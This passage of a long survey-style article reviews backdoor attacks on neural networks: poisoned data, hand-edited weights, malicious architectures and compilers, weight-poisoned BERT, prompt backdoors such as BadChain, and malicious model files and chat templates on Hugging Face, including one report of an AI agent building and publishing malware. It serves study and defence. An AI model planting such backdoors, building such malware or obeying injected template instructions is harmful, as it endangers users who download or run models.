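On ImageNet, a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel and a physical toy each had a 99% success rate as triggers, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also planted backdoors that did more than force one wrong label. A network that counted the faces in a photograph switched to identifying four particular people when one pixel was turned off. It identified them correctly 62% of the time, while the network without the backdoor gave the matching output 4% of the time. A classifier of film reviews labelled as positive 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood, so anyone who wrote such a review could set off the backdoor without knowing it existed.

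The network learns from false examples, but the stored dataset never contains them, so checking it would reveal nothing. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey, ranks this as the attack with the widest range of victims, because it tampers with code that many people use. But the attacker has to leave the change in source code that others can read. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think careful review could catch it, but the automated tests in three popular libraries they examined checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

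### Backdoors that need no false examples

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors without doing any training. The attacker directly changes some of a trained network's weights so that neurons which normally contribute little respond to the trigger and push the output towards the chosen class. The attacker needs full access to the weights and a few ordinary inputs, between 50 and 250 in the experiments, to check that the changes do not spoil normal behaviour. These inputs need not come from the training set.

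Across four image tasks, the success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most. Those numbers exclude the cases left blank in the results table, where a trigger did not suit the data or where neither editing by hand nor poisoning produced a working backdoor. For the harder tasks, the attacker also tailored the trigger to the network, much as the Purdue group did. Even so, the experiment establishes Hong and colleagues' narrow point that poisoning is only one way to plant a backdoor.

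In *BadNets*, the attacker could not change the network's architecture because the user had specified it and would notice extra parts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) drops that restriction. Its attacker inserts a small extra network that detects the trigger, without retraining the main network, and the reported success rate is 100%.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built a backdoor into a network's architecture. They added a connection from the input image to a late layer, with a trigger detector made from standard operations. The detector should add almost nothing on ordinary images, but when the trigger is present, it adds large values that disrupt the rest of the calculation. A user can discard the attacker's weights, train from random ones on clean data and still end up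 with a backdoored network. The researchers questioned whether users would notice the backdoor, since many copy architectures from other people's open-source code.

In return, the attacker gives up control over which wrong label the network gives, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers will process the disruption. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the backdoored network was 80.2% accurate on clean images and 10.0% accurate on triggered ones, the same as random guessing. A network without the backdoor scored 81.4% and 77.8%. The backdoored result comes from the best of 50 networks. Bober-Irizar and colleagues reason that an attacker could also choose the best one, but an attacker who publishes only the architecture could not.

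The compiler, which translates a trained network into instructions for a particular kind of hardware, comes later still. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker controls the compiler, or at least the part of it that serves one type of device. The attacker might distribute a precompiled model or a doctored copy of the compiler, or contribute malicious code to an existing compiler project. The data, the architecture and the weights can all be free of tampering. In the earlier definition's terms, θ′ equals θ\*, but the program that runs no longer computes f(x; θ\*).

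Clifford and colleagues report 100% success and no change in the output for clean inputs. This is less surprising than it would be for a trained backdoor, because the compiler inserts a fixed rule and the network does not have to learn anything. The rule can also use a complicated trigger that is unlikely to occur by chance. The text trigger has 22 bits of entropy, or roughly 4 million equally likely possibilities, and does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The image trigger has 300 bits, or about 2 × 10^90 possibilities.

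Clifford and colleagues argue that a defender who knew the style of trigger still could not search for it. This seems right for images, but an automated search through 4 million texts might be feasible. The defender's other option is to search the compiled machine code, which Clifford and colleagues expect to be very difficult.

### Which backdoors survive retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared three of these methods on the same type of network. They simulated a user who fine-tunes a backdoored model for German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, the handcrafted one disappeared after one epoch (a single pass through the new data), and the architectural one remained. In a separate test, they reset all the weights and trained the networks on photographs of faces. This removed the poisoned and handcrafted backdoors, as expected, but the trigger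 still cut the accuracy of the network with the architectural backdoor by a factor of eight.

The result for handcrafted backdoors seems to contradict Hong and colleagues. In their tests, five epochs of fine-tuning reduced the success rate of handcrafted backdoors by about 11 percentage points, compared with up to 16 for poisoned ones. But Hong and colleagues retrained on the same task and had designed their changes to resist it, whereas the Belgian test switched to a new dataset. The handcrafted attack had also been the weakest of the three in the CIFAR-10 comparison, before any fine-tuning. Neither result shows whether handcrafted backdoors generally survive fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always remove one, since in the limit it amounts to training from scratch.

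Light retraining is less of a threat to the attacker. The Purdue group retrained the last two layers of their backdoored age estimator to recognise gender. The new network was 76.2% accurate on clean faces, close to the 76.7% of a network derived from a model with no backdoor. On faces with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 56.0%, while the other network scored 74.8%. With only two possible answers, 56% is not much better than guessing. As with the Swedish signs in *BadNets*, the attacker could no longer choose the label.

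In federated learning, a backdoor gradually fades as honest participants continue training the model. How quickly it fades depends on how often similar inputs occur in their data. Even a fairly weak word-prediction backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds after a single attack, and an attacker can renew it if the server selects them again.

Retraining does not stop the attacks on software, because it changes the model's weights and leaves the malicious code in place. A user who retrains with the same altered loss code will plant the backdoor again, and a user who compiles new weights with a malicious compiler will get another backdoored program. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same argument about malicious architectures. It cites a second demonstration, a backdoor called Shadow Logic from the security company HiddenLayer, which persisted after full retraining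 on ImageNet.

### The routes compared

Attackers can also plant backdoors at other stages. Clifford and colleagues mapped the steps from raw data to running program and matched published attacks to them. One attack they list uses only clean training examples but changes their order. Another stays dormant until the user quantises the model (stores its weights at lower precision to save memory). Others edit the program after compilation, or change the weights in a computer's memory while the model is running.

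*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* uses a simpler division into data poisoning, weight backdoors and architectural manipulation. This division is convenient for describing which component the attacker altered, but it gives little information about the attacker's position. An attacker might change weights as a hired trainer, as someone who republishes a popular model, or as the owner of one phone among thousands, and each would need different access. The table therefore lists the component and the attacker's position separately.

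| Route | Component altered | Attacker's position | False training examples? | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Stored training data | Contributor or insider who can add a few examples | Yes, in the victim's dataset | Fades with fine-tuning; clean training from scratch removes it |
| Altered published model | Weights, through further training | Someone who downloads and republishes a model | Yes, but only in the attacker's substitute data | Partly survived retraining of the last two layers |
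| Federated learning | Weights that a participant submits | One or more participants in shared training | Yes, in the attacker's own data | Fades as honest participants continue training |
| Altered training code | Calculation of the loss | Contributor to a software library | Yes, but only in memory during training | Returns if the user trains with the same code |
| Handcrafted weights | Weights, directly | Hired trainer or supplier with full access to the model | No | Mixed results for fine-tuning; training from scratch removes it |
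| Malicious architecture | Structure of the network | Author of model code that others copy | No | Survives training from scratch |
| Malicious compiler | Compiled program | Supplier of a compiler, part of one or a precompiled model | No | Survives, because it does not depend on the weights |

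## The model supply chain as a source of risk

Several of these routes begin with a model, or part of one, published for others to download. In the 2017 version of *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues examined how users find, download and retrain such models, which they called the "model supply chain" by analogy with the supply chains of physical products. They wanted to know whether anyone could carry out the attack they had simulated with Swedish road signs.

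Reuse of pretrained networks was common. One paper on off-the-shelf image features already had more than 1,300 citations, and several tutorials recommended starting from a pretrained network. Gu and colleagues therefore looked at how easily an attacker could deliver a backdoored network to people who followed this advice.

### How users checked a download

Their main example was the Caffe Model Zoo, at the time the most popular source of pretrained models. Caffe was a software framework for building neural networks, and the Zoo was a wiki page listing 39 models, mostly for image tasks such as identifying flowers, faces or types of car. A typical entry linked to a short page on the code-hosting site GitHub that gave the model's name, a web address for the weights and a hash. The weights were often too large for GitHub, so they were usually stored on another server.

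A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. If even one weight changes, the hash almost certainly changes. A user can run the same calculation on the downloaded file and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the user has the same file that the publisher hashed.

Caffe came with a script that downloaded a model and checked its hash against the one listed on the model's page, but many users seem to have downloaded models by hand and skipped this check. The page for a popular image model called Network in Network listed a hash that did not match the file. It had 49 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that someone had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 pages listed no hash.

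By the 2019 journal version, the Zoo listed 44 models, and 20 of the 27 GitHub pages it linked to had no hash. That left seven models a user could check, and the hash for Network in Network was still wrong. The download script failed on 22 of the 27, so Gu and colleagues believed that most users were downloading models by hand. The inference is reasonable, but they did not ask any users.

Gu and colleagues also examined the Keras framework, which automatically downloaded the weights when a programmer asked for one of its standard models. The Keras code listed a hash for each model and passed it to the download function, but a bug stopped the function from checking it. When they replaced one hash with zeros, Keras still downloaded and loaded the model. In one way the bug was worse than a missing hash, because a careful user who read the code would have thought Keras was checking the file.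 They reported it to the developers.

Gu and colleagues found no sign that anyone had planted a backdoor in either collection, but found that tampering would probably have gone unnoticed. A tampered model could also have spread beyond Caffe users, since conversion scripts turned Caffe models into the formats of six other frameworks, including TensorFlow and Apple's CoreML.

### What a matching hash rules out

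The 2017 paper describes three ways to introduce a backdoored model into the Zoo. An attacker could edit the wiki, break into the server that held the weights, or alter the file on its way to a user over an unencrypted connection. A hash gives some protection against the last two. But an attacker who edits the wiki can link to their own page, which lists a hash of the backdoored file. The 2019 version leaves wiki editing out of its list, which makes hashes look more useful than they are.

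Discussions of the supply chain often merge three problems:

| Problem | Source of the harm | Does checking the hash expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases a trojaned model | Behaviour the network has learned, which a trigger sets off | No, because the publisher hashed the trojaned file |
| The publisher releases a model file with malicious code | Instructions that run when a program loads the file | No, because the publisher hashed the malicious file |
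| Someone replaces an honest publisher's model, on the server or in transit | Whatever the replacement file contains | Yes, if the attacker could not also change the published hash |

An attacker can replace a model with a trojaned network or a file containing malicious code. A hash can reveal the swap, but not whether the original was safe. It helps to store the hash separately from the file, as the Caffe Zoo usually did, because an attacker who controls a server holding both can replace both.

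Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) state in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that users can trust downloaded weights only as far as they trust whoever originally distributed them. The digital signatures that Gu and colleagues recommend do not remove the need for this trust, because a dishonest publisher can sign a trojaned model.

Other safeguards work differently against trojaned weights and malicious code. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. Switching to a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, removes that danger but does not remove a learned backdoor, which consists entirely of numbers. Retraining may weaken a learned backdoor, but malicious code will already have run before retraining starts.

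### Backdoors designed to survive retraining

In the Swedish test the backdoor survived partial retraining, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the model gave. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) set out to restore that control. They note that the class an attacker wants to target often does not exist in the published model. For example, a public face recognition network has no labels for a particular company's employees, and the company adds them later by replacing and retraining the last layers.

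Their "latent backdoor" is tied to the earlier layers, which the user keeps. Let h stand for those layers and g for the ones the user retrains. The attacker collects pictures of the target person and alters h so that a picture of anyone, once it has the trigger on it, produces nearly the same internal result as a picture of the target:

h(any face with the trigger) ≈ h(target's face)

The user then trains g to attach the target's name to h(target's face). Because g receives almost the same numbers for any face with the trigger, it will usually attach the target's name to that face too. This training in effect completes the backdoor, which nobody can find beforehand by testing the published model's answers because that model has no label for the target yet.

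Yao and colleagues tried this on four tasks, using at most 50 pictures of the target:

| Task after retraining | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, from a backdoored original | Clean accuracy, from an honest original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues' description of the accuracies as comparable is fair for three of the tasks, but the face network lost 5.6 points. A user with no clean version for comparison might not notice the drop. Even when the attacker had only one picture of the target, average success rates ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces.

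For the attack to work, the attacker must guess which class a future user will add and compute a trigger to suit the network. Randomly generated triggers succeeded less than 20% of the time in the traffic sign test. The user must also leave the altered layers unchanged. An attacker can encourage this by recommending which layers to freeze, as honest publishers do. Google's and Facebook's tutorials suggested retraining only the last layer. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tested, only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, and it sometimes reduced accuracy.

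Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive even when the user retrains the whole model. They used poisoned examples to corrupt the weights of BERT, a language model that Google had released for others to adapt, then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data as a user would. They call the attack "weight poisoning", which is model poisoning in the sense of corrupting a model before its release. The triggers were rare letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb". These seldom appear in fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning does little to change how the model represents them.

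When the attacker knew which dataset the user would fine-tune on, the best method gave these results:

| Task | Triggered texts given the attacker's label | Same measure without a backdoor | Clean score, poisoned | Clean score, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 4.2% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Toxic language | 100% | 7.3% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Spam | 57.8% | 0.4% | 98.8 | 99.0 |

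The clean score is accuracy for the sentiment task. For the other two tasks, it is macro F1, which averages performance across classes. Kurita and colleagues think spam was harder because the messages contain so many obvious signs of spam. When the attacker had only a similar dataset, the method still gave 100% on sentiment and at least 96.7% on toxic language. On spam it gave 60.5%, but the clean score fell to 68.8, a drop that a user would almost certainly notice.

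The 100% results also depend on the user's training settings, which the attacker does not control. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the attack's success rate on sentiment classification fell from 100% to 65%. The higher learning rate left the backdoor in place and made the model slightly worse on ordinary reviews.

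A cruder attack, which trained on poisoned examples without preparing for fine-tuning, also reached a 100% success rate on sentiment under the standard settings when the attacker knew the user's dataset. Full fine-tuning is therefore not a dependable way to clean a model, even when the attacker hasn't prepared for it. The more sophisticated method made a bigger difference when the user chose a higher learning rate and smaller batches, where it kept a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 39.5% for the cruder one.

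Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies as triggers. The model classified every negative text they tested as positive when it contained the names, and its accuracy on clean text was 92%. This seems closer to what a real attacker might want than a backdoor triggered by "cf", because people write company names in reviews anyway.

### From a research term to a policy concern

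Policy writers soon broadened the idea. Microsoft had already included the machine learning supply chain in its 2019 list of failures. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020), written for a German think tank, defines the chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware needed to develop a model. Herpig's account starts with data collection, a stage earlier than the published model that Gu and colleagues had started with. A photograph on a social media profile can become part of the chain years later if somebody scrapes it to train a face recognition system. For models that continue learning in use, the chain also extends past release.

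Herpig argued that policymakers were paying too little attention, and cited a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Herpig's recommendations include better tracing of where components come from, fail-safes for when a model misbehaves, and a catalogue of criteria that service providers should meet.

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses on the datasets, pretrained models and software libraries that developers share. Lohn describes an imaginary language application that uses code and models from the company Hugging Face. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face's code, which relied on libraries from Google and Facebook. Amazon delivered the models, and Microsoft's GitHub hosted much of the code. A developer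 at the end of this chain could hardly find out who had shaped every part of it. Lohn wanted the US government to list the most critical shared resources, check them, and offer them from a trusted source.

To show that people poison shared resources, Lohn cites real attacks on conventional software, such as the SolarWinds intrusion. The examples of poisoned models come from research. One is a language model with "cf" and "bb" as triggers. Lohn calls such models "badnets", turning the title of the 2017 paper into an ordinary noun. These examples were a good reason to take precautions in 2021, but they were not evidence that anyone was attacking users with trojaned models.

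The supply chain view also complicates classification. Herpig maps attacks onto the supply chain, treating backdoor insertion as an attack and the chain as the place where it happens. Lohn sorts attacks by the resource the attacker corrupts, so a face recognition system that reacts to certain glasses appears under datasets and a language model that reacts to "cf" appears under pretrained models, although both have backdoors. If a threat framework has one entry for backdoors and another for the supply chain, the same attack can belong in both.

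### Public model hubs in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, and attackers use it. Most of the documented cases involve malicious code, and several included no working model.

In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious model files that Hugging Face's scanner had missed because they used an unusual form of compression, according to a summary by Hive Security. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported a fake copy of Qwen2, a well-known Chinese language model. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The attacker had used an outdated file format that was already known to get past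 scanners.

Other attackers rely on a familiar name and a set of instructions. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI release with a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The hub showed more than 200,000 downloads, but that figure is probably a poor guide to the number of victims, since an advisory quoted on longform.social calls the download numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". In October, Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026) reported a large batch of fakes that mined cryptocurrency on people's computers, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

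By November an AI agent was also publishing fake models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent's first fake model ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after upload and exposed its passwords. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog, the company that investigated, found no sign of a real victim.

The software that loads models has also had weaknesses. In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The same month, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an AI-driven break-in at the hub and advised users to replace their access tokens, which let software act on a user's account. Someone with a stolen token could, in principle, replace a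 model under its owner's name, and a hash that the hub calculated afterwards would match the replacement.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the largest search so far, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, about one in 650,000. They had 2,428 downloads in total, which the title wrongly equates with victims. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the models but that a copy of one remained on Ollama, another model-sharing service.

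Two of the five models contained a Windows program hidden after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The attacker also used the chat template, a small program, stored in the same file, that assembles the model's input. The templates would have passed inspection on the day the models were uploaded, but a few days later the attacker changed them so that the model would generate requests for users to run a command that started the hidden program.

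The other attacker's template is harder to classify. When the user's message contains a certain phrase, the template secretly adds an instruction to download and run a script, which targets AI agents that can operate a computer. It resembles a backdoor because a trigger activates hidden behaviour, but the weights are ordinary and the network is following the instructions it receives. Loading the file does no harm either. Defenders could remove the behaviour by replacing the template, but not by retraining the weights.

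The public evidence for trojaned weights still seems to consist of demonstrations. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, says the problem "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers altered to give false information and uploaded to a public hub to show that they could. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* also relies on demonstrations when it discusses backdoored models.

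Attackers may have tried to spread models with learned backdoors without anyone noticing, because these backdoors are harder to detect than malicious code. Malicious code has to do something on the victim's computer, such as contact a server, and investigators can look for that. But a learned backdoor produces only a wrong answer, which may look like an ordinary error. Düzgün's tool searches for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running the models, so it could have scanned many networks with trojaned weights and reported them all as clean.

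## Is a backdoor a kind of poisoning? The arguments on both sides

Lohn sorted backdoors by the resource the attacker corrupted. Among researchers who survey attacks on machine learning, some treat backdoors as a kind of data poisoning, some give them a class of their own, and some sort attacks by the stage at which they happen.

Whether backdoors count as poisoning affects what people take to be evidence about them. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which industry practitioners named data poisoning as their main worry about attacks on machine learning. Whether those practitioners were worried about backdoors depends on what they thought the term covered. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) says that poisoning already happens in practice. Its examples are Tay, a Microsoft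 chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. Both are evidence of poisoning, but neither involved a trigger, so they are hardly evidence that anyone plants backdoors.

### The case for inclusion

The argument for treating backdoors as poisoning has two premises:

1. Poisoning is any corruption of what goes into a model before its owner starts to use it.
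2. Nobody can put a backdoor in a model without corruption of this kind.

If both are true, every backdoor attack is a poisoning attack. Cinà and colleagues hold a version of this view restricted to training data. They divide data poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, using the example of a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. In an indiscriminate attack, someone swaps the labels on many training pictures, and the classifier gets worse at recognising both animals. In a targeted attack, the poisoned examples make it mistake one particular dog for a parrot, while it gets almost every other picture right. In a backdoor attack, someone puts yellow stickers on a small share of the training pictures and labels them as parrots, so the classifier learns to call anything with a yellow sticker a parrot.

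In this example, the backdoor looks like a kind of poisoning because the indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks all corrupt training data. They differ only in which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong: every input in the indiscriminate attack, one picture or a few in the targeted attack, and every picture with a sticker in the backdoor attack. Grouping them together also helps with testing. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that results for both backdoors and triggerless poisoning depended heavily on how researchers had set up their tests, so they built standard benchmarks that cover both.

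The classification from the 2000s also seems to support counting backdoors as poisoning. A poisoned sticker influences training, which makes the attack causative, and it makes the model give the attacker's answer, which is an attack on integrity in the broad sense. People who agree that backdoors are poisoning can still disagree about where they belong within it. Writers usually call backdoors targeted, but they mean different things by the word. In the 2000s classification, a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, so a backdoor that works on every stickered picture lies somewhere between targeted and indiscriminate. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* calls backdoors targeted because the attacker usually chooses the wrong label. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, makes backdoor poisoning a subset of targeted poisoning because it depends on specific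 inputs. Cinà and colleagues place backdoor poisoning alongside targeted poisoning rather than within it, and describe backdoors as the more ambitious.

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that, if poisoning means corrupting training data, an attacker who edits the weights or the architecture plants a backdoor without poisoning anything. Cinà and colleagues concede that some attackers tamper with the weights and others alter the training loss, but they discuss only those who corrupt data. Their division therefore supports only the modest claim that backdoors planted by data poisoning are data poisoning, and leaves other backdoors unclassified.

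One reply is to widen the definition of "poisoning", but covering every backdoor takes several steps. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count any attack on training or fine-tuning as poisoning. They call it data poisoning when the attacker changes only the data, and model poisoning when the attacker changes the training procedure and hands over the resulting model. This definition covers the malicious trainer in *BadNets* but, read strictly, not someone who edits the weights by hand after training. *IU* (2026), a paper about a backdoor with nearly invisible triggers, uses "model poisoning" for changes to a network's parameters or architecture. That covers hand-edited weights but not a malicious compiler, which changes neither.

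The words "before its owner starts to use it" are also a problem, because an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model that is already in service. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Rakin and colleagues that changes individual bits of a model's weights in a computer's memory. Flipping 84 bits out of 88 million was enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier.

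To include all of these, poisoning has to mean any tampering with the system itself rather than its inputs. Both premises are then true, provided the first drops its time limit. But the term then excludes only attacks that don't alter the system, such as adversarial examples and the theft of a model or its training data. This is the old causative class, extended to software and hardware. A company told that its system was "poisoned" in this sense wouldn't know whether to check the dataset, the weights, the compiler or the memory.

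Even this may not be wide enough to cover everything that researchers call a backdoor. In *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, Xu and Parhi (2025) describe backdoor attacks as a special type of data poisoning, yet they include BadChain, which according to Reese and colleagues requires no access to a model's training data or parameters. The attacker plants misleading worked examples in the prompt, and a trigger in the user's question then makes the model reason incorrectly. The success rate averaged 97% on GPT-4. *BadTemplate* (2026) calls attacks of this sort "testing-time" backdoors. Someone who favours inclusion can reasonably answer that the model has no hidden behaviour here, because it is only following the text in its prompt. That answer preserves premise 2, but it implies that a number of researchers are misusing the word "backdoor".

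### The case for separation

Surveys from 2020 give four reasons to classify backdoors separately from poisoning: the attacker may be the model's supplier, the model stays accurate on clean inputs, the attack requires a second step when the model is in use, and the defences differ. No survey relies on all four.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* places data poisoning in the data collection and preparation stage, but says that an attacker can plant a backdoor at every stage except testing. Li and colleagues describe who controls what in three common situations. Someone who publishes a dataset controls only the data, and the user can still clean it, change the training or alter the finished model. A training platform controls the data and the training, but not the model structure that the customer specified. Someone who supplies a finished model controls everything until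 it is used. A user who can reach that model only through an online interface can do little except screen the inputs.

These differences matter a great deal to a defender, but they don't separate backdoors from poisoning. Chen and colleagues imagine an insider who plants a backdoor by adding about 50 images to an employer's dataset, so the attacker doesn't have to be a supplier. A malicious supplier also doesn't need a trigger. Cinà and colleagues mention research on attacks that make a model less fair, or increase its energy use and response time, without reducing its accuracy. A customer who checked only accuracy would accept such a model.

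The survey contrasts backdoors with "conventional" poisoning, and its claim about clean accuracy is true of that kind of poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy and so can be detected with a test set. Targeted poisoning, however, can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues, known as Poison Frogs. The attacker slightly alters some correctly labelled training pictures so that the network's internal representation of them resembles its representation of one chosen picture. After training, the network puts the chosen picture in the wrong class but still does well on others, so a held-out test doesn't reveal the attack. Cinà and colleagues say that the attack fails if the user also retrains the layers that compute the representation.

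Li and colleagues deal with the problem by dividing data poisoning into a classical kind and an advanced kind, and comparing each with backdoors:

| Attack | Inputs the model gets wrong | Ordinary inputs | What the attacker exploits | Attacker's control over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Any input the attacker has modified with the trigger | Right | The model's excessive capacity to learn | Controls training |
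| Classical data poisoning | Inputs in general | Often wrong | The sensitivity of the training process | Can change only the training set |
| Advanced data poisoning | A few chosen inputs, unmodified | Right | The model's excessive capacity to learn | Can change only the training set |

In this comparison, backdoors have more in common with advanced data poisoning than the two kinds of data poisoning have with each other. Neither backdoors nor advanced data poisoning change how the model handles ordinary inputs, and Li and colleagues give the same explanation for why both work. The trigger is the only difference between them, because the other difference suggested by the last column conflicts with Li and colleagues' own account of the poisoned public dataset, where a backdoor attacker controls only the data.

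Goldblum and colleagues classify attacks by whether they use a trigger. They separate training-only attacks, in which the attacker just corrupts the training data, from attacks on both training and testing, which they say people often call backdoors or trojans. In the second kind, the attacker must also get a trigger into the input, such as a sticker on a sign or a phrase in a document. This extra step is a burden, but it lets the attacker change the model's behaviour on a much broader range of inputs. It also gives the defender another chance to stop the attack. Li and colleagues compare a backdoor to a lock and its trigger to a key, and note that an attack fails if a defender removes either one or stops them from matching.

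However, some backdoors work without the attacker changing the input. The introduction to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* states that an attacker has to change both the model and the input, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's formal definition drops the second requirement to include triggers that already occur in ordinary inputs. Their example is a classifier that labels any film review naming Ed Wood as positive.

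Someone who wants to keep the categories separate can reply that the trigger still has to be present, whoever put it there, but Poison Frogs also needs the chosen picture to turn up before anything goes wrong. The two attacks differ in how the attacker specifies A. In Poison Frogs, A is a picture picked in advance, while in a backdoor attack it is a rule that also applies to inputs that did not exist when the backdoor was planted. For example, somebody can put a sticker on a stop sign made after the backdoor was planted, or write a new review that names Ed Wood. This seems the best reason to have a separate word for backdoors, even though attackers often plant them by poisoning data.

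The rule also explains why a backdoored model stays accurate on clean inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a model cannot give both the correct answer and the attacker's answer to the same input, so a naturally occurring trigger has to be rare. If one review in a thousand names Ed Wood, the backdoor can lower accuracy on ordinary reviews by at most 0.1 percentage points, however well it works. If one in five does, any reasonable test set will contain many of them. Preserved accuracy therefore follows from a small A and is not a separate feature of backdoors. A targeted attack on one picture preserves accuracy even more.

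The argument that backdoors and classical poisoning need different defences has a similar weakness. Evaluating a model on a test set exposes classical poisoning but misses backdoors, and filtering incoming data for triggers doesn't help against classical poisoning, which has none. But Li and colleagues also cite a training method that limits the influence of individual examples, and say it may help against both.

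### Sorting by stage

A third approach is to set the question aside and classify attacks by when they happen. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, divide a model's life into five stages: pre-training (here the collection and preparation of data), training, post-training, deployment and inference. They then define three classes of attack that must all meet the same conditions. The change to the input or the weights should be hard to notice, ordinary inputs should get correct answers, and altered inputs should get wrong ones.

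As before, θ\* stands for the honest weights, θ′ for the attacker's and l for the label the attacker wants. Let x be an ordinary input with the correct label y, and x′ an altered version of it. Leaving aside the mathematics of noticeability, the classes are as follows:

| Class | When it happens | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attack | Pre-training or training, then inference | f(x; θ′) gives y, and f(x′; θ′) gives l |
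| Weight attack | Post-training or deployment, then inference | The same, starting from a working model θ\* and keeping θ′ close to it |
| Adversarial example | Inference only | f(x; θ\*) gives y, and f(x′; θ\*) gives l |

In the table, an adversarial example leaves the honestly trained weights θ\* in place, while the other two attacks replace them with θ′. A backdoor attack and a weight attack can produce models that behave identically, with the same trigger and the same wrong label, but they are in different classes because the weight attacker starts with a finished model. Flipping the 84 bits, which Li and colleagues call a backdoor attack, is therefore a weight attack here. The weight-attack class also includes attacks without triggers, because these attacks can target chosen inputs that nobody has altered.

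Sorting attacks by stage is supposed to avoid making either backdoors or poisoning a subtype of the other. Wu and colleagues do not quite achieve this, since they have no class called poisoning. They include data poisoning only as one of two routes to a backdoor, alongside control of the training process. This reverses the argument that backdoors are a kind of poisoning, and it is possible because their scheme largely leaves out poisoning without a backdoor. Their definition of adversarial machine learning requires that ordinary inputs get correct answers, which excludes indiscriminate attacks. Poison Frogs fits their definition of a backdoor attack only if the chosen picture counts as an altered input with zero alteration.

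*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses stages in a way that seems easier to defend. It describes every backdoor on several axes, including the stage of injection, the type of trigger, and whether the poisoned examples carry false labels. The stage can be data poisoning, tampering with the parameters, or applying a trigger at inference, though the last confuses using a backdoor with planting one. Backdoors that enter at different stages still belong to the same class. The same axes would work for attacks without triggers. For example, Poison Frogs would share a stage with the glasses attack but differ from it on the trigger.

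### A means and a result

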